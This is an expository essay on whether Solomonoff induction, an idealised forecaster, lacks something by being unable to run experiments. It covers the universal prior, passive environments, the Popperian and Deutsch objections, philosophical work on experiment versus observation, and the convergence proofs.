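# Whether a pure forecaster needs to run experiments: prediction and action in idealised agents

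## What a pure forecaster is and what counts as an experiment

Solomonoff induction is an idealised forecasting method that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It reads data one symbol at a time and gives a probability for each possible next symbol. It averages the predictions of every hypothesis that a computer program can express, giving more weight to shorter programs. No real computer can run it, but theorists study it as a standard for how well anyone could learn from data with unlimited computing power. Critics often complain that it only receives data, whereas scientists design experiments. Defenders answer, as one did in a 2011 online exchange, that it is only meant to forecast.

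In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) treat the scientific method as a special case of inductive reasoning and argue that any problem of induction can be turned into a problem of continuing a sequence. Predicting tomorrow's weather, next week's share prices and the colour of the next raven are all problems of this kind. If they are right, a perfect forecaster of sequences could do a large part of what scientists do without running an experiment. Whether it would still lack something depends on what the forecaster does and on what counts as an experiment.

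### Forecasting a sequence

Most people continue the sequence 1, 3, 5, 7 with 9, because they suppose that these are the odd numbers. Shane Legg points out in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), that the formula 2n − 1 + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4) produces the same four numbers and then 33. Both rules fit the four numbers equally well. People prefer the odd numbers because they are simpler, and a theory of forecasting has to define that preference precisely.

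The theory usually works with strings of 0s and 1s. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) defines a predictor as a function that takes any finite string of bits and returns a probability for each of the two possible next bits. A pure forecaster does only this. It receives data and outputs probabilities for the next data, and the theory assumes that its output does not influence what it receives. Any computer file consists of bits, so the definition also covers data such as video. In Arbital's introductory dialogue *Solomonoff induction*, a robot with a webcam rolls out to watch a sunrise. Forecasting the sunrise then means assigning probabilities to all the video frames that the camera might deliver next.

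The forecaster learns by Bayesian updating. It starts with a list of hypotheses and a prior probability for each. When data arrives, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Legg's example is a coin that is either fair, two-headed or two-tailed, with a prior of one third for each. Four tosses come up heads, which rules out the two-tailed coin. The probability of four heads is 1/16 for the fair coin and 1 for the two-headed coin, so their updated probabilities are 1/17 and 16/17. To predict the fifth toss, the forecaster averages the predictions of both remaining hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities, rather than using only the more probable one. The probability of another head is therefore 16/17 + (1/17 × 1/2) = 33/34.

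The weak spot is the one third given to each hypothesis. Equal shares depend on how one lists the hypotheses, so they are less neutral than they sound. As Legg notes, the list "biased to heads, biased to tails, fair" gives the fair coin a third, while the list "biased, fair" gives it a half. With infinitely many hypotheses, equal shares are impossible, because any positive share, repeated infinitely many times, adds up to more than 1.

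### The universal prior

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, got the prior from the length of computer programs. He considered a universal Turing machine, which is an idealised computer that can run any program, and let the probability of a sequence depend on the lengths of the inputs that make the machine print it. One can picture somebody writing a program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. A particular program of five bits turns up with probability 1/32, and every further bit halves the chance. The weight of a string x is then the total chance of hitting on some program whose output begins with x:

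$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here U is the machine, p is a program, ℓ(p) is its length in bits, and the asterisk stands for whatever the program prints after x. These starting weights, which halve with each extra bit of program length, are the universal prior. To forecast the next bit, one rescales the weights of x followed by 0 and x followed by 1 so that they add up to 1.

In the coin-tossing picture, the programs' weights can add up to more than 1 unless we restrict which programs are valid. For example, if "0", "1" and "01" were all valid, their weights would be 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, which add up to 5/4. The usual remedy, as Arbital explains, is to require that no valid program begins with another valid program.

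To illustrate the whole procedure, suppose a machine has only three programs: "always 0", which takes 2 bits, "repeat 01 forever", which takes 3 bits, and "0101, then 1s forever", which takes 5 bits.

| Program | Length | Starting weight | Weight after 0101 | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0 | – |
| 0101... for ever | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 0101, then 1s for ever | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1/32 | 1 |

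All three programs print 0 first, so the first 0 doesn't change their relative weights. Before the second bit, "always 0" has 8/13 of the total weight, and the forecaster gives another 0 a probability of about 62%. The second bit is 1, which rules out "always 0". The next two bits, 0 and 1, fit both remaining programs, so their weights don't change. After 0101 the weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 4 to 1, so the forecaster gives 0 an 80% probability of coming next. If the next bit is 1, only the five-bit program remains, and the forecaster expects 1s from then on.

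The real sum runs over infinitely many programs, so the forecaster never becomes quite certain, because some long program always matches the data so far and then does something else. To include chance processes, one can average over programs that give probabilities instead of programs that print a fixed sequence. Legg reports that the two versions agree up to a constant factor. No computer can work out the sum exactly, because no general method can tell whether a program that has printed nothing yet will print the right string or run for ever without printing anything.

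The forecast also depends on the choice of machine. The lengths 2, 3 and 5 in the toy case are stipulated, and arguably no choice would have been neutral. On another machine, "0101, then 1s for ever" might be the shorter of the two survivors, and the forecast after 0101 would then lean towards 1.

Any two universal machines can simulate each other, so the lengths of their shortest programs for any string differ by at most a fixed number of bits. That number can be large, and Sterkenburg stresses that for any given string there are two machines whose weights differ by an arbitrarily large factor. Solomonoff proved that the forecaster's total expected error stays finite whenever a computable process generates the data, so the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate.

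Unlimited computing power and an agreed machine would remove these difficulties, and the forecaster would still have no say in what it receives.

### Passive environments

A passive environment is a source of data that the learner's outputs do not affect. Legg calls the restriction to such environments the main theoretical limitation of Solomonoff induction. His examples of passive environments are the movement of the planets and the stock market, provided the forecaster is not rich enough to move prices. He contrasts these with chess, where a player must predict the opponent but also makes moves that affect the opponent's replies.

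The stock market is the most instructive of the three because it shows that passivity depends partly on the forecaster. A large fund and a pensioner with a few shares may follow the same prices with the same method. The market is very nearly passive for the pensioner, but not for the fund once it trades on its forecasts, because its trades are large enough to move prices.

A passive system can still act. Legg describes a game in which somebody repeatedly tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they land the player guesses whether they will show zero, one or two heads. A right guess wins both coins. The player acts and has money at stake, but her guess doesn't affect how the coins fall. If the coins are fair, her best strategy is to guess "one" every time. Hutter, in *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, describes such cases as a step from prediction towards action. The system's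 loss depends on both its choice and the outcome, but the probability of the outcome does not depend on the choice. If the player also knows the payoffs in advance, she needs only a good forecast to make the guess that looks best in each round, because no guess affects later rounds.

When the probability of the next symbol depends on the learner's past actions as well as on past symbols, the history must include both, and a choice that looks best now may make later outcomes worse. The standard way to add actions to Solomonoff induction is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent. It forecasts with a universal prior over environments that respond to actions, and it picks the actions with the highest expected reward.

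Legg's use of "limitation" reflects the subject of his thesis, intelligence, which he defines as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. A system that can only forecast falls short of that by definition. He makes the same objection to the C-Test, an intelligence test that asks for the continuation of letter sequences, because a very good sequence predictor could score highly and be helpless at anything that requires interaction. He does not fault Solomonoff induction's forecasts, and thinks one might consider the problem of induction solved if only the method were computable. His statement therefore supports the critics much more if they want a theory of intelligent behaviour than if they want to show that the forecasts themselves are defective.

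### Three things that "experiment" can mean

An astronomer who points her telescope at Mars instead of Jupiter is making a query. She chooses which existing fact to look at, without changing either planet. In Arbital's dialogue, a computer scientist named Ashley raises a worry about Solomonoff induction, which is that learning can go much faster when the learner picks the questions. Her friend Blaine replies that a record of everything Ashley has seen reflects her choices about where it was useful to look. A forecaster that receives the record therefore gets the answers to intelligent questions, even though somebody else asked them. Suppose Ashley has read *Hamlet* and then watches a box display 20, 15, 2, 5, 15, 18. Anyone with the record of everything she has seen can work out as well as she can that the numbers spell "to be or", and that 14 probably comes next.

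Blaine's reply is good, but it depends on Ashley choosing sensibly what to look at. Years of footage of a blank wall would support few forecasts. Ashley also partly notices that her decision to tilt her head changes the next picture but does not appear in the record, so the forecaster has to predict her as well as the world. For queries, then, the questions are how much more data a forecaster needs when it cannot choose what to observe, and whether there are facts it will never learn because nobody happens to look.

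Other experiments change something. A barometer's needle falls before a storm, so a forecaster with years of readings will rightly raise its probability of rain when the needle drops. But if somebody pushes the needle down with a finger, no storm follows. The push is an intervention because it sets the needle from outside, so that air pressure no longer determines where it points. More ordinary readings may not help the forecaster with this case, because "low pressure moves the needle and brings the rain" and "the falling needle brings the rain" can imply the same probabilities for every reading as long as nobody touches the instrument. An intervention therefore raises a question about content, namely whether a record of which events occur together can settle what would happen if someone intervened.

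A pure forecaster can receive the results of other people's interventions. One of Legg's illustrations of inductive inference is a physicist who fires particles into a gas chamber and then tries to infer the laws behind the tracks. Firing the particles is an intervention, but the inference starts from the tracks. A pure forecaster given the tracks could attempt the same inference, but it could not ask for the particles to be fired again at a different energy.

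Legg's formal definition of a passive environment does not distinguish queries from interventions. It requires that the next observation not depend on the learner's actions, and turning a telescope and pushing a needle both change the next observation. The night sky is therefore passive for a camera bolted to a roof but not for an astronomer turning her telescope, even though she does not affect the planets. Distinguishing queries from interventions requires some model of the world behind the observations and of which parts of it an action leaves unchanged.

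Exploration is different again, because it depends on the agent's reason for acting: the agent takes an action for what it will reveal, even if that means less immediate reward. Legg compares two agents. One finds a way to earn 0.5 a round and sticks to it. The other tries things out for 90 rounds, averaging 0.1 a round, and then earns 1 a round. After 100 rounds the cautious agent is ahead by 50 to 19. The explorer catches up at round 162, and after 1,000 rounds it leads by 919 to 500. Which agent does better depends on how much later rewards count. If each round counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, the explorer does better only when that fraction is above roughly 0.991.

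The explorer in Legg's example gives up 0.4 reward a round for 90 rounds, 36 in all, to learn something it can use later. A pure forecaster can't make this trade because it has no reward to give up and takes no actions. It is an open question at this point whether a theory of good forecasting could ever provide a reason to give up reward for information, or whether the reason has to come from a goal that somebody adds to the forecaster.

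## Philosophical arguments: is the lack of experiments a fault?

### The 2011 exchange

In April 2011, followers of the philosopher Karl Popper argued about Solomonoff induction with readers of LessWrong, a discussion site where most regulars favour Bayesian reasoning. Popper held that people arrive at theories by guessing at the solution to a problem and then looking for errors in the guess, never by generalising from data. He called this approach critical rationalism. The thread, *Bayesianism versus Critical Rationalism*, contains the complaint that a forecaster cannot run experiments and two quite different answers to it.

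One of the Popperians argued that Solomonoff induction does things in the wrong order. It starts from a stream of data and looks for short programs that fit it. Scientists, on this view, start with a problem and think of a theory that might solve it, and the theory determines which observations are worth making. Astronomers photographed the stars around the eclipsed sun in 1919 because Einstein's theory implied that the sun would bend their light. Without such a theory, the Popperian argued, nobody could tell which data are relevant.

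Part of this complaint is a misunderstanding. A defender correctly replied that priors come before observations, since the forecaster has all its hypotheses, with their weights, before the first bit arrives. But the forecaster never uses them to decide what to observe, so that part of the complaint is correct.

The Popperian also objected that scientists reject most theories by argument, without testing them, and that Solomonoff induction has no place for such criticism. The physicist David Deutsch gives an example in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997). Nobody bothers to test whether eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold, because the theory doesn't explain how grass would do so. The defenders answered that Solomonoff induction gives less weight to longer programs, and so to some of the theories that people would reject by argument. A program that describes human bodies and then adds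 a special rule about grass is longer than one without the rule. If the rule takes 20 extra bits, the program's weight falls by a factor of about a million. It is much less clear whether program length captures everything people mean by a bad explanation.

Defenders of Solomonoff induction replied that it can't design experiments because it is a forecaster. They granted that real agents do more than forecast, but said this is no criticism of forecasting, just as it is no fault in a speedometer that it doesn't steer the car.

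Another participant thought that the Popperians had focused on the wrong point, and proposed a contest in which the entire scientific community tries to predict the same incoming stream as Solomonoff induction. Either Solomonoff induction eventually stops making errors, or the scientists also keep making errors that look random to them, or both. The contest is fair, but the scientists must accept whatever data the stream delivers, which they normally don't have to do. The participant concluded that human scientists do not face the same problem as Solomonoff induction, because they choose which questions to work on, design experiments, and have no fixed boundary between data and theory.

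A Popperian answered that the comparison is still fair, since scientists and the forecaster are both trying to create knowledge. The two sides were assuming different tasks. A system that can't pick its questions does only part of the work of creating knowledge, but picking questions isn't part of forecasting a given stream.

One participant, unconvinced by either side, complained that people who want something above Bayesian updating never say how it works. They offer words such as "criticism" and "human judgement", which describe what the process feels like. So the Popperians had found a task that Solomonoff induction leaves out, but they had no theory of that task.

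### Deutsch's oracle

In the first chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*, David Deutsch imagines that an alien visitor gives us an oracle, a machine that can predict the outcome of any possible experiment but explains nothing. His target is instrumentalism, the view that scientific theories are only tools for making predictions. If instrumentalists were right, we would have no further use for theories once we had the oracle.

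Deutsch thinks that we would need explanations as much as ever, even if we had an oracle that could predict the outcome of any experiment. Suppose we want to build a spaceship. If we give the oracle a design and the details of a test flight, it may predict that the ship will explode on take-off. Its prediction will not show us how to prevent the explosion, and the oracle could not have produced the design. To improve the design, we have to understand how the ship is supposed to work.

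Deutsch's objection is nearly the opposite of the complaint about experiments. He thinks a perfect predictor lacks explanations, and that the ability to run experiments would not supply them. In his view, such an oracle would replace experiments, saving us the cost of laboratories and the lives of test pilots, but we would still need theories. The saving would also be limited, because somebody must describe each experiment to the oracle, and running the experiment may be easier than describing it. He adds that the physical world is already an oracle of this kind, since it gives us the result of any experiment we carry out.

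The spaceship objection applies only to users with limited time and computing power. With unlimited time, an owner of the oracle who knows nothing about engineering could list every possible design in order of length, ask about a test flight for each, and stop at the first ship the oracle predicts will return safely. No human could do this. Even if a design took only 300 bits to describe, there would be about 10⁹⁰ candidates, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. People therefore need explanations to choose which designs to ask about. But Solomonoff induction already assumes unlimited computing power, and a user with the same power could find a working ship without understanding anything. Somebody would still have to want a spaceship and decide what counts as a successful flight.

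So the example mainly shows that someone must ask the questions, and that people with limited time need explanations to ask good ones. It shows that prediction is insufficient in principle only if understanding is worth having for its own sake. Many scientists would say it is, and would want to know why a ship explodes even if they had a list of ships that don't.

The oracle is also more powerful than a pure forecaster. It answers questions about any experiment, including those nobody will ever run, while Solomonoff induction predicts how one actual history continues. To ask Solomonoff induction about the spaceship, one would have to give it a fictional record in which somebody builds the ship and prepares it for launch, but its guarantee of a finite total error covers only data that really arrive. A defender who grants Deutsch the oracle for the sake of argument therefore assumes more than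 Solomonoff induction provides.

### What defenders claim for Solomonoff induction

Whether the lack of experiments is a fault depends on what one claims for Solomonoff induction. The defenders who replied about experiments in 2011 made only the modest claim that it is an ideal of prediction, and the complaint fails against that claim. To refute that claim, a critic would need a data stream on which Solomonoff induction forecasts badly and some other method forecasts well.

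Other defenders claim much more. Rathmanner and Hutter write that, through Solomonoff, one can argue that "the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference is solved". Their treatise expands an earlier paper by Hutter, which they say argues that Solomonoff induction "essentially solves the induction problem". Because they count the scientific method as inductive reasoning, their claim seems to cover science too. They also accept the instrumentalism that Deutsch attacks, at least from what they call a purely utilitarian point of view, on which "only the predictions and not the models themselves are of importance".

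The claim about induction is separate from the claim about science. The problem of induction, which David Hume posed in the eighteenth century, is how to justify conclusions about things we have not yet experienced. Being able to run experiments does not make this problem easier, because a chemist who has run the same reaction a thousand times still has to justify expecting the same result tomorrow. Critics can doubt that Solomonoff induction solves Hume's problem, for instance because its forecasts depend on an arbitrary choice of machine, but its inability to run experiments is not a further reason for doubt.

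The Popperian objection is stronger against the claim about science, because almost every account of the scientific method includes designing experiments. Rathmanner and Hutter describe scientists as making models to explain past data and then using the models to predict, but they do not mention how scientists came to have those data and not others. The Popperian is right that Solomonoff induction leaves out an important part of science if it is meant as a formal version of everything scientists do.

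A narrower position is that Solomonoff induction could be a complete theory of what to conclude from evidence without being a theory of which evidence to collect. A table in the treatise comparing induction with deduction suggests a way to defend this. It matches Solomonoff's probabilities with Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics. Those axioms settle what follows from what, and hardly anyone faults them as a formalisation of proof for not identifying which theorems are worth trying to prove. Rathmanner and Hutter come close to the narrower position when they suggest that optimal intelligence may be nothing more than optimal inference combined with optimal decision making, in which case choosing an experiment would belong to decision making.

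That is a good defence, although nobody would say that set theory formalises mathematicians' daily work. It also assumes that the two parts can be separated cleanly, so that what one should conclude from evidence does not depend on whether one produced it. One well-known argument about experiments appears to challenge this assumption.

### Why an experiment might confirm a law more easily

Scientists often prefer experimental data to observational data, yet philosophers' theories of evidence mostly treat the two alike. The philosopher Samir Okasha offers a Bayesian reason for the preference in *Experiment, Observation, and the Confirmation of Laws* (2011). He argues that experiment usually confirms laws more easily than observation does, though he notes that observation did confirm Kepler's laws of planetary motion.

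The argument rests on the rule that a Bayesian must update on everything she has learned. Okasha illustrates the rule with a simplified version of an example by the philosopher Roger Rosenkrantz. Four men leave their hats at the door of a party, and the hypothesis is that each goes home with somebody else's. If we learn only that the first three men took other people's hats, we should become more confident in the hypothesis. But suppose we learn that the first man took the second man's hat, the second took the third's, and the third took the first's. Then the only hat left for the fourth man is his own, so the hypothesis is false even though three of its predictions came true.

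A law of the form "all Fs are G" implies that if a particular object is F, it is also G, but not that the object is both. Someone who comes across an object that is F and G has therefore learned more than the law implies, and the extra information may count against the law. By contrast, an experimenter testing whether impure water boils above 100°C adds impurities to a pure sample and heats it. She already knows that the sample is impure, so the law implies that it will boil above 100°C. If it does, and she was not certain of the result beforehand, the law must become more probable. Researchers cannot run this kind of test on the generalisation that all meteorites reaching the earth are more than 5 cm across, because they can only come across meteorites and measure them.

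In a short 1967 paper, "The White Shoe is a Red Herring", the statistician I. J. Good used numbers to show how much the extra information can matter. In his example, we know that we live in one of two worlds, and the law in question is that all crows are black.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Black crows | 100 | 1,000 |
| White crows | 0 | 1 |
| Other birds | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance that a random bird is a black crow | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
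| Chance that a random crow is black | 1 | 1,000 in 1,001 |

Suppose we pick a bird at random from all birds, and it is a black crow. This is about ten times as likely in B as in A, so it is fairly strong evidence for B, where the law is false. Suppose instead that somebody picks a bird at random from the crows alone, and we then look at its colour. The bird is certain to be black in A and very slightly less certain to be black in B, so a black bird favours A by a factor of 1.001. We see a black crow in both cases, but drawing one from all birds also suggests that crows are common, which favours B because it has more crows.

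On the same figures, a random bird that is not a crow also favours A, by a factor of about 1.0009, because A has fewer crows. A random sparrow therefore supports the law almost as well as a crow that we asked for and found to be black. If A is the actual world, an observer who asks for crows, and returns each one before the next draw, needs about 2,300 of them to reach odds of ten to one for the law. An observer who takes whatever bird comes along needs more, but only about 3,400 on average. These results depend on Good's stipulation that there are only two possible worlds and that we know how many crows each contains. Real ornithologists do not know such things, so a sparrow gives them no useful evidence about the law.

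The obvious objection is that the order of learning makes no difference to a Bayesian, who finishes with the same probabilities after learning "crow" and then "black" as after learning both at once. In Good's example, if the two worlds start out equally probable, learning that a random bird is a crow lowers the probability of A from 50% to 9.090%, and learning that it is black raises it to 9.098%. Okasha replies that there is still a difference in kind, because the second step has to be a confirmation, while an observer who learns everything at once may get no confirmation at all. He grants that this reply may seem weak, and it does, because the confirmation raises the probability by less than a hundredth of a percentage point after a fall of 41 points.

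His deeper reply is that making something true is not Bayesian learning. The experimenter knew that the sample was pure before she added the impurities, and afterwards she knows that it is impure. Bayesian updating cannot take anyone from certainty in a statement to certainty in its opposite, so he concludes that the objection about order does not apply to experiments.

This argument seems too hasty, at least for a forecaster of sequences. "The sample is pure at noon" and "the sample is impure at one o'clock" can both be true. A forecaster can be certain of the first, give the second a probability of 30%, and update in the ordinary way when the experimenter adds the impurities. The point behind Good's crows still holds, though. Because the experimenter added the impurities herself, she learns nothing about how common impure water is from finding them in the sample. A forecaster that reads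 her notebook needs to draw the same conclusion, and it can do so only if the notebook, or something else in the forecaster's history, indicates that she added them.

Okasha's most important concession here is that the experimenter's epistemic situation, meaning what she already knows when the result comes in, confirms the law, and that manipulation is only one way to get into that situation. An ornithologist who wants to test whether all ravens are black can go to a sanctuary that he knows contains only ravens. He already knows that every bird he looks at there is a raven, and he has not changed any of them. Okasha chooses to call this a rudimentary experiment. He says the same of the 1919 eclipse expedition, which physicists list among the experimental tests of general relativity. Arthur Eddington did nothing to the sun or the stars, but he travelled to the island of Principe, where his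 measurements would bear on the theory.

On this definition, performing an experiment means deliberately getting into a position where the right result would confirm the law. A pure forecaster can't do anything deliberately, so it can't perform experiments even in this generous sense, but it can still be in the right position. If its data always give a bird's species before its colour, it knows that each raven is a raven before it learns that it is black. It then gets the same confirmation as the ornithologist, provided it also knows how the birds came to be in the record.

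The definition also shows how hard it is to distinguish experiment from observation. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, allowed in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that the distinction might be useful in practice, but wrote that "I do not yet see that it admits of any solid analysis". Okasha, who quotes this remark in a footnote, defines "experiment" clearly, but his definition includes visits to bird sanctuaries.

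### Whether changing the world matters in itself

Some philosophers think that manipulation matters more than Okasha's concession suggests. In *Why Experiments Matter*, Currie and Levy defend the traditional view that experiments are a privileged way to confirm hypotheses. Their model is Isaac Newton's work on sunlight in the 1660s. Newton passed a beam of sunlight through a prism, which spread it into a spectrum. A hole let a small part of the spectrum through to a second prism, which bent the light again. When he turned the first prism so that a different colour went through the hole, the light landed in a different place on the far screen. He concluded that sunlight is a mixture of rays that bend by different amounts.

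Currie and Levy find three kinds of control in this work. Newton isolated a beam from other influences, manipulated it by turning the prism while he kept other things fixed, and could repeat the procedure as often as he liked, with small changes, until he had the exact relation between the angle of the prism and the position of the light. The beam was also what they call a specimen, a typical example of what he wanted to study. Only experiments combine control with specimens. Computer simulations offer plenty of control, but a simulated sunbeam is not sunlight, and observing real specimens in the field allows little control.

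Currie and Levy consider the reply that natural events sometimes serve as experiments. For example, parasitism has evolved many times among flowering plants, and the biologist Lindell Bromham compares each parasitic lineage to one treatment in an experiment on how fast genes change. Currie and Levy accept the likeness but point out that natural cases seldom recur with the small, systematic variations that Newton could produce at will. If such variations occurred by luck, the evidence could be as good as an experimenter's, but they think this almost never happens.

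Boyd and Matthiessen, in *Observations, Experiments, and Arguments for Epistemic Superiority in Scientific Methodology*, argue that the benefits credited to manipulation come from other things. They call one method superior to another if its results reliably discriminate between more of the hypotheses in question, and they ask whether physical manipulation in itself makes a method superior in this sense. They overstate Okasha's view when they read him as saying that only manipulation can confirm laws, but they make good use of his sanctuary example. They note that observers are deliberately positioned in every observational science they know of. If that is enough to gain the benefits of experiment, then those benefits do not come from manipulation.

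Boyd and Matthiessen propose three features that make data more informative: a clear signal, a good account of the background (everything else that contributes to the measurements), and a wide range of conditions under which the thing of interest occurs. Research on neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with matter, shows why manipulation does not always give data more of these features than observation does. Nuclear reactors produce many neutrinos under human control, but also a lot of noise. The IceCube observatory instead watches a cubic kilometre of ice at the South Pole for flashes of light from neutrinos that arrive from space. Which method is better depends on what the physicists want to know. Boyd and Matthiessen answer the claim that nature rarely repeats itself by saying that it depends on the process. Mass extinctions are rare, but cosmic rays arrive continuously, at a rate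 no laboratory could easily match.

Randomised trials are the hardest case for Boyd and Matthiessen. A researcher who randomly assigns patients to a drug or a placebo spreads all other differences between patients roughly evenly across the two groups, including differences nobody has thought of. Boyd and Matthiessen accept that this is valuable, but say it is most valuable where researchers know least about what else might affect the result. Astronomers who compare active galaxies with quiet ones, for example, can choose quiet ones of similar shape and brightness. This is a reasonable answer for astronomy, but matching deals only with the factors astronomers know about, so it doesn't fully replace random assignment. Proofs rather than examples are needed to establish when questions of cause can be settled from a record without interventions.

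Boyd and Matthiessen also set aside arguments about what experiments could show in principle. Astrophysicists might learn more about how ring galaxies form if they could smash galaxies together, but they can't, so the supposed superiority of experiments doesn't help them decide what to do. This approach is sensible for working scientists but less helpful for judging Solomonoff induction, which is itself a standard of what is possible in principle and which no working scientist can use either. Boyd and Matthiessen allow that the argument for experiments may succeed from a "God's eye view", which is roughly the view from which idealised forecasters are studied.

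Both pairs of authors attribute any advantage of experiments to the data that experiments produce. If Currie and Levy are right, a forecaster that receives only observations of naturally occurring events will usually have poorer evidence than one that receives experimental records. This does not imply that the forecaster would reason from those records any worse than the scientists who wrote them.

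Boge (2024), in *Re-Assessing the Experiment/Observation-Divide*, argues that field observation can have a systematic advantage over experiment because it leaves its object alone. His main example is the studies at Western Electric's Hawthorne plant, which were meant to show how lighting affects productivity. The researchers dimmed the lights step by step, and output did not fall until the room was about as dark as a moonlit night. Later analysts concluded that the attention the workers received had raised their motivation and hidden the effect of the lighting. Observers can avoid such problems by concealing that they are observing, as a mystery shopper does. Experimenters can mislead subjects about the purpose of a study, but they still have to intervene, and people who suspect that they are in an experiment may behave differently. Boge finds a similar drawback in medical trials, where strict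 eligibility rules make the comparison cleaner but can exclude patients for whom the treatment works differently.

Mikhalevich, in *Intervention and Experiment*, takes up the Bayesian argument and says that it should not matter how a researcher came to know that an object is F. For example, psychologists who ask whether socially intelligent animals are also good at causal reasoning test animals that earlier studies have shown to be socially intelligent, rather than creating such animals themselves. She makes the same point about John Snow, who traced cholera in nineteenth-century London to contaminated water by comparing households with different water supplies. She argues that he would have got the same result if he had piped the contaminated water to randomly chosen homes himself. The comparison works because, by her account, the supply to a given house was effectively random. Where it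 isn't, comparing existing households could give a very different answer from assigning the water at random.

Mikhalevich argues that the real benefits of intervention are convenience and access. She illustrates convenience with the work of Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth, who spent years watching baboons in Botswana and came to believe that the animals keep track of one another's rank. To test this, they spliced recordings so that a high-ranking baboon seemed to give a submissive call in answer to a threat from a lower-ranking one. Baboons who heard this exchange looked towards the loudspeaker for longer than those who heard a normal one. Real reversals of rank are rare but do occur, so in her view patient observers could eventually have collected the same evidence without a loudspeaker. Intervention also gives access to things that may never appear on earth unless somebody makes them,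 such as certain particles. She adds that telescopes and detectors also give access to things we could not otherwise observe, without changing them.

She argues that convenience is a practical advantage rather than an epistemic one, because the playback gave no stronger evidence than natural reversals would have given. This is right for a single piece of evidence but harder to accept for a whole inquiry, since researchers who stop after ten years will know less if the events they need occur only once in fifty years. A pure forecaster has to wait for those events to occur or for someone else to run an experiment.

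## Proofs about forecasting data one did not choose

In 1978, Ray Solomonoff published a mathematical guarantee for forecasters that cannot choose their data. It puts a finite limit on the total difference between his method's probabilities and the true ones, even over an infinite future. The limit holds no matter who or what selected the data, provided that a computer program could calculate the true probabilities.

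### The convergence theorem

At each step there are two numbers to compare: the true probability that the next bit is 1, given all the bits so far, and the probability that Solomonoff induction gives. If the true probability is 70% and the forecast is 50%, the squared error is 0.2², or 0.04. A source that involves chance could produce many different streams, so one averages the squared errors over those streams in proportion to their probability. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives Solomonoff's result for binary sequences as

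$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\mu\left[\big(\xi(1\mid x_{<t}) - \mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\right] \;\le\; \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

Here μ is the true source, ξ is the forecaster, x with the subscript "<t" is the sequence of bits before step t, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the source's probabilities. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most about 347, which is 1,000 × (ln 2)/2, plus a constant that does not depend on the source.

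The forecaster makes infinitely many forecasts, so a finite total means its errors must shrink towards zero. With a total of 347, it can expect to be off by 0.1 or more at most about 34,700 times, and by 0.5 or more at most about 1,390 times. We cannot tell from the theorem when these errors will happen. Hutter (2009) points out in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* that forecasts can be relatively poor at steps whose number has a short description, such as the billionth, because a short program can make a pattern change exactly there. He had a proof of this for the weights before rescaling, and conjectured that it also holds after rescaling.

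Even someone who knows the true probabilities of a biased coin will often guess wrong, so Hutter also compares numbers of wrong guesses. Suppose one forecaster knows the source and another uses Solomonoff induction, and each guesses every bit at random according to its own probabilities. If the source has a 1,000-bit program and the first forecaster makes a million errors, the second exceeds that total by fewer than about 38,000.

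*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) includes a proof that forecasts about the whole remaining stream, not just the next bit, also approach the true probabilities. One such forecast is the probability that a particular headline ever appears in front of the camera.

### How the proof works

For example, suppose that the true source is the program "0101, then 1s for ever" from the earlier three-program toy machine. This program has a weight of 1/32 out of a total of 13/32, so its starting share is 1/13.

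| Actual bit | Forecaster's probability for it | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1st: 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2nd: 1 | 5/13 | 0.379 |
| 3rd: 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4th: 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5th: 1 | 1/5 | 0.640 |
| all later bits: 1 | 1 | 0 |

The probabilities in the middle column multiply to 5/13 × 1/5 = 1/13, the true program's starting share. The product can never fall below that share, because the forecaster's average always includes the true program's own predictions. Every bad forecast makes the product smaller, so the forecaster can make only a limited number of them. The squared errors add up to 1.02, below the theorem's limit of 1.73 for a five-bit program.

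The general proof begins with the same fact about shares. For every string x, the forecaster's probability is at least the true probability times the source's starting weight:

$$\xi(x) \;\ge\; 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x)$$

Mathematicians call this property dominance, and it implies that the logarithm of μ(x)/ξ(x) never exceeds K(μ) × ln 2. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, so this logarithm is a sum with one term for each bit. Each term, averaged over the streams the source might produce, is a relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The total relative entropy is therefore at most K(μ) × ln 2, or about 693 for a 1,000-bit source.

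It remains to get from relative entropy to squared errors. If the true probability of a 1 is a and the forecast is b, then

$$2(a-b)^2 \;\le\; a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

For a fair coin and a forecast of 90%, the left side of the inequality is 0.32 and the right side is 0.51. The inequality implies that the squared error is at most half the relative entropy at every step, so the total squared error is at most half of 693, or about 347.

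Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, call dominance the key to the convergence results. Sterkenburg draws from this the sceptical conclusion that convergence does not depend on the preference for short programs. Any prior that gives each computable source some positive weight also has dominance, even if it favours complicated sources over simple ones. The preference for short programs does affect the size of the limit for each source.

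Dominance also leads to a result that assumes nothing about the source. It uses log loss, which is one bit when a forecaster gave 50% to what then happened, two bits when it gave 25%, and so on. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) explains that Solomonoff induction's total loss exceeds that of any other forecasting program by at most the length of that program. For example, a program that always predicts 0 has no loss on an endless stream of 0s, while Solomonoff induction has a small loss that is within this bound.

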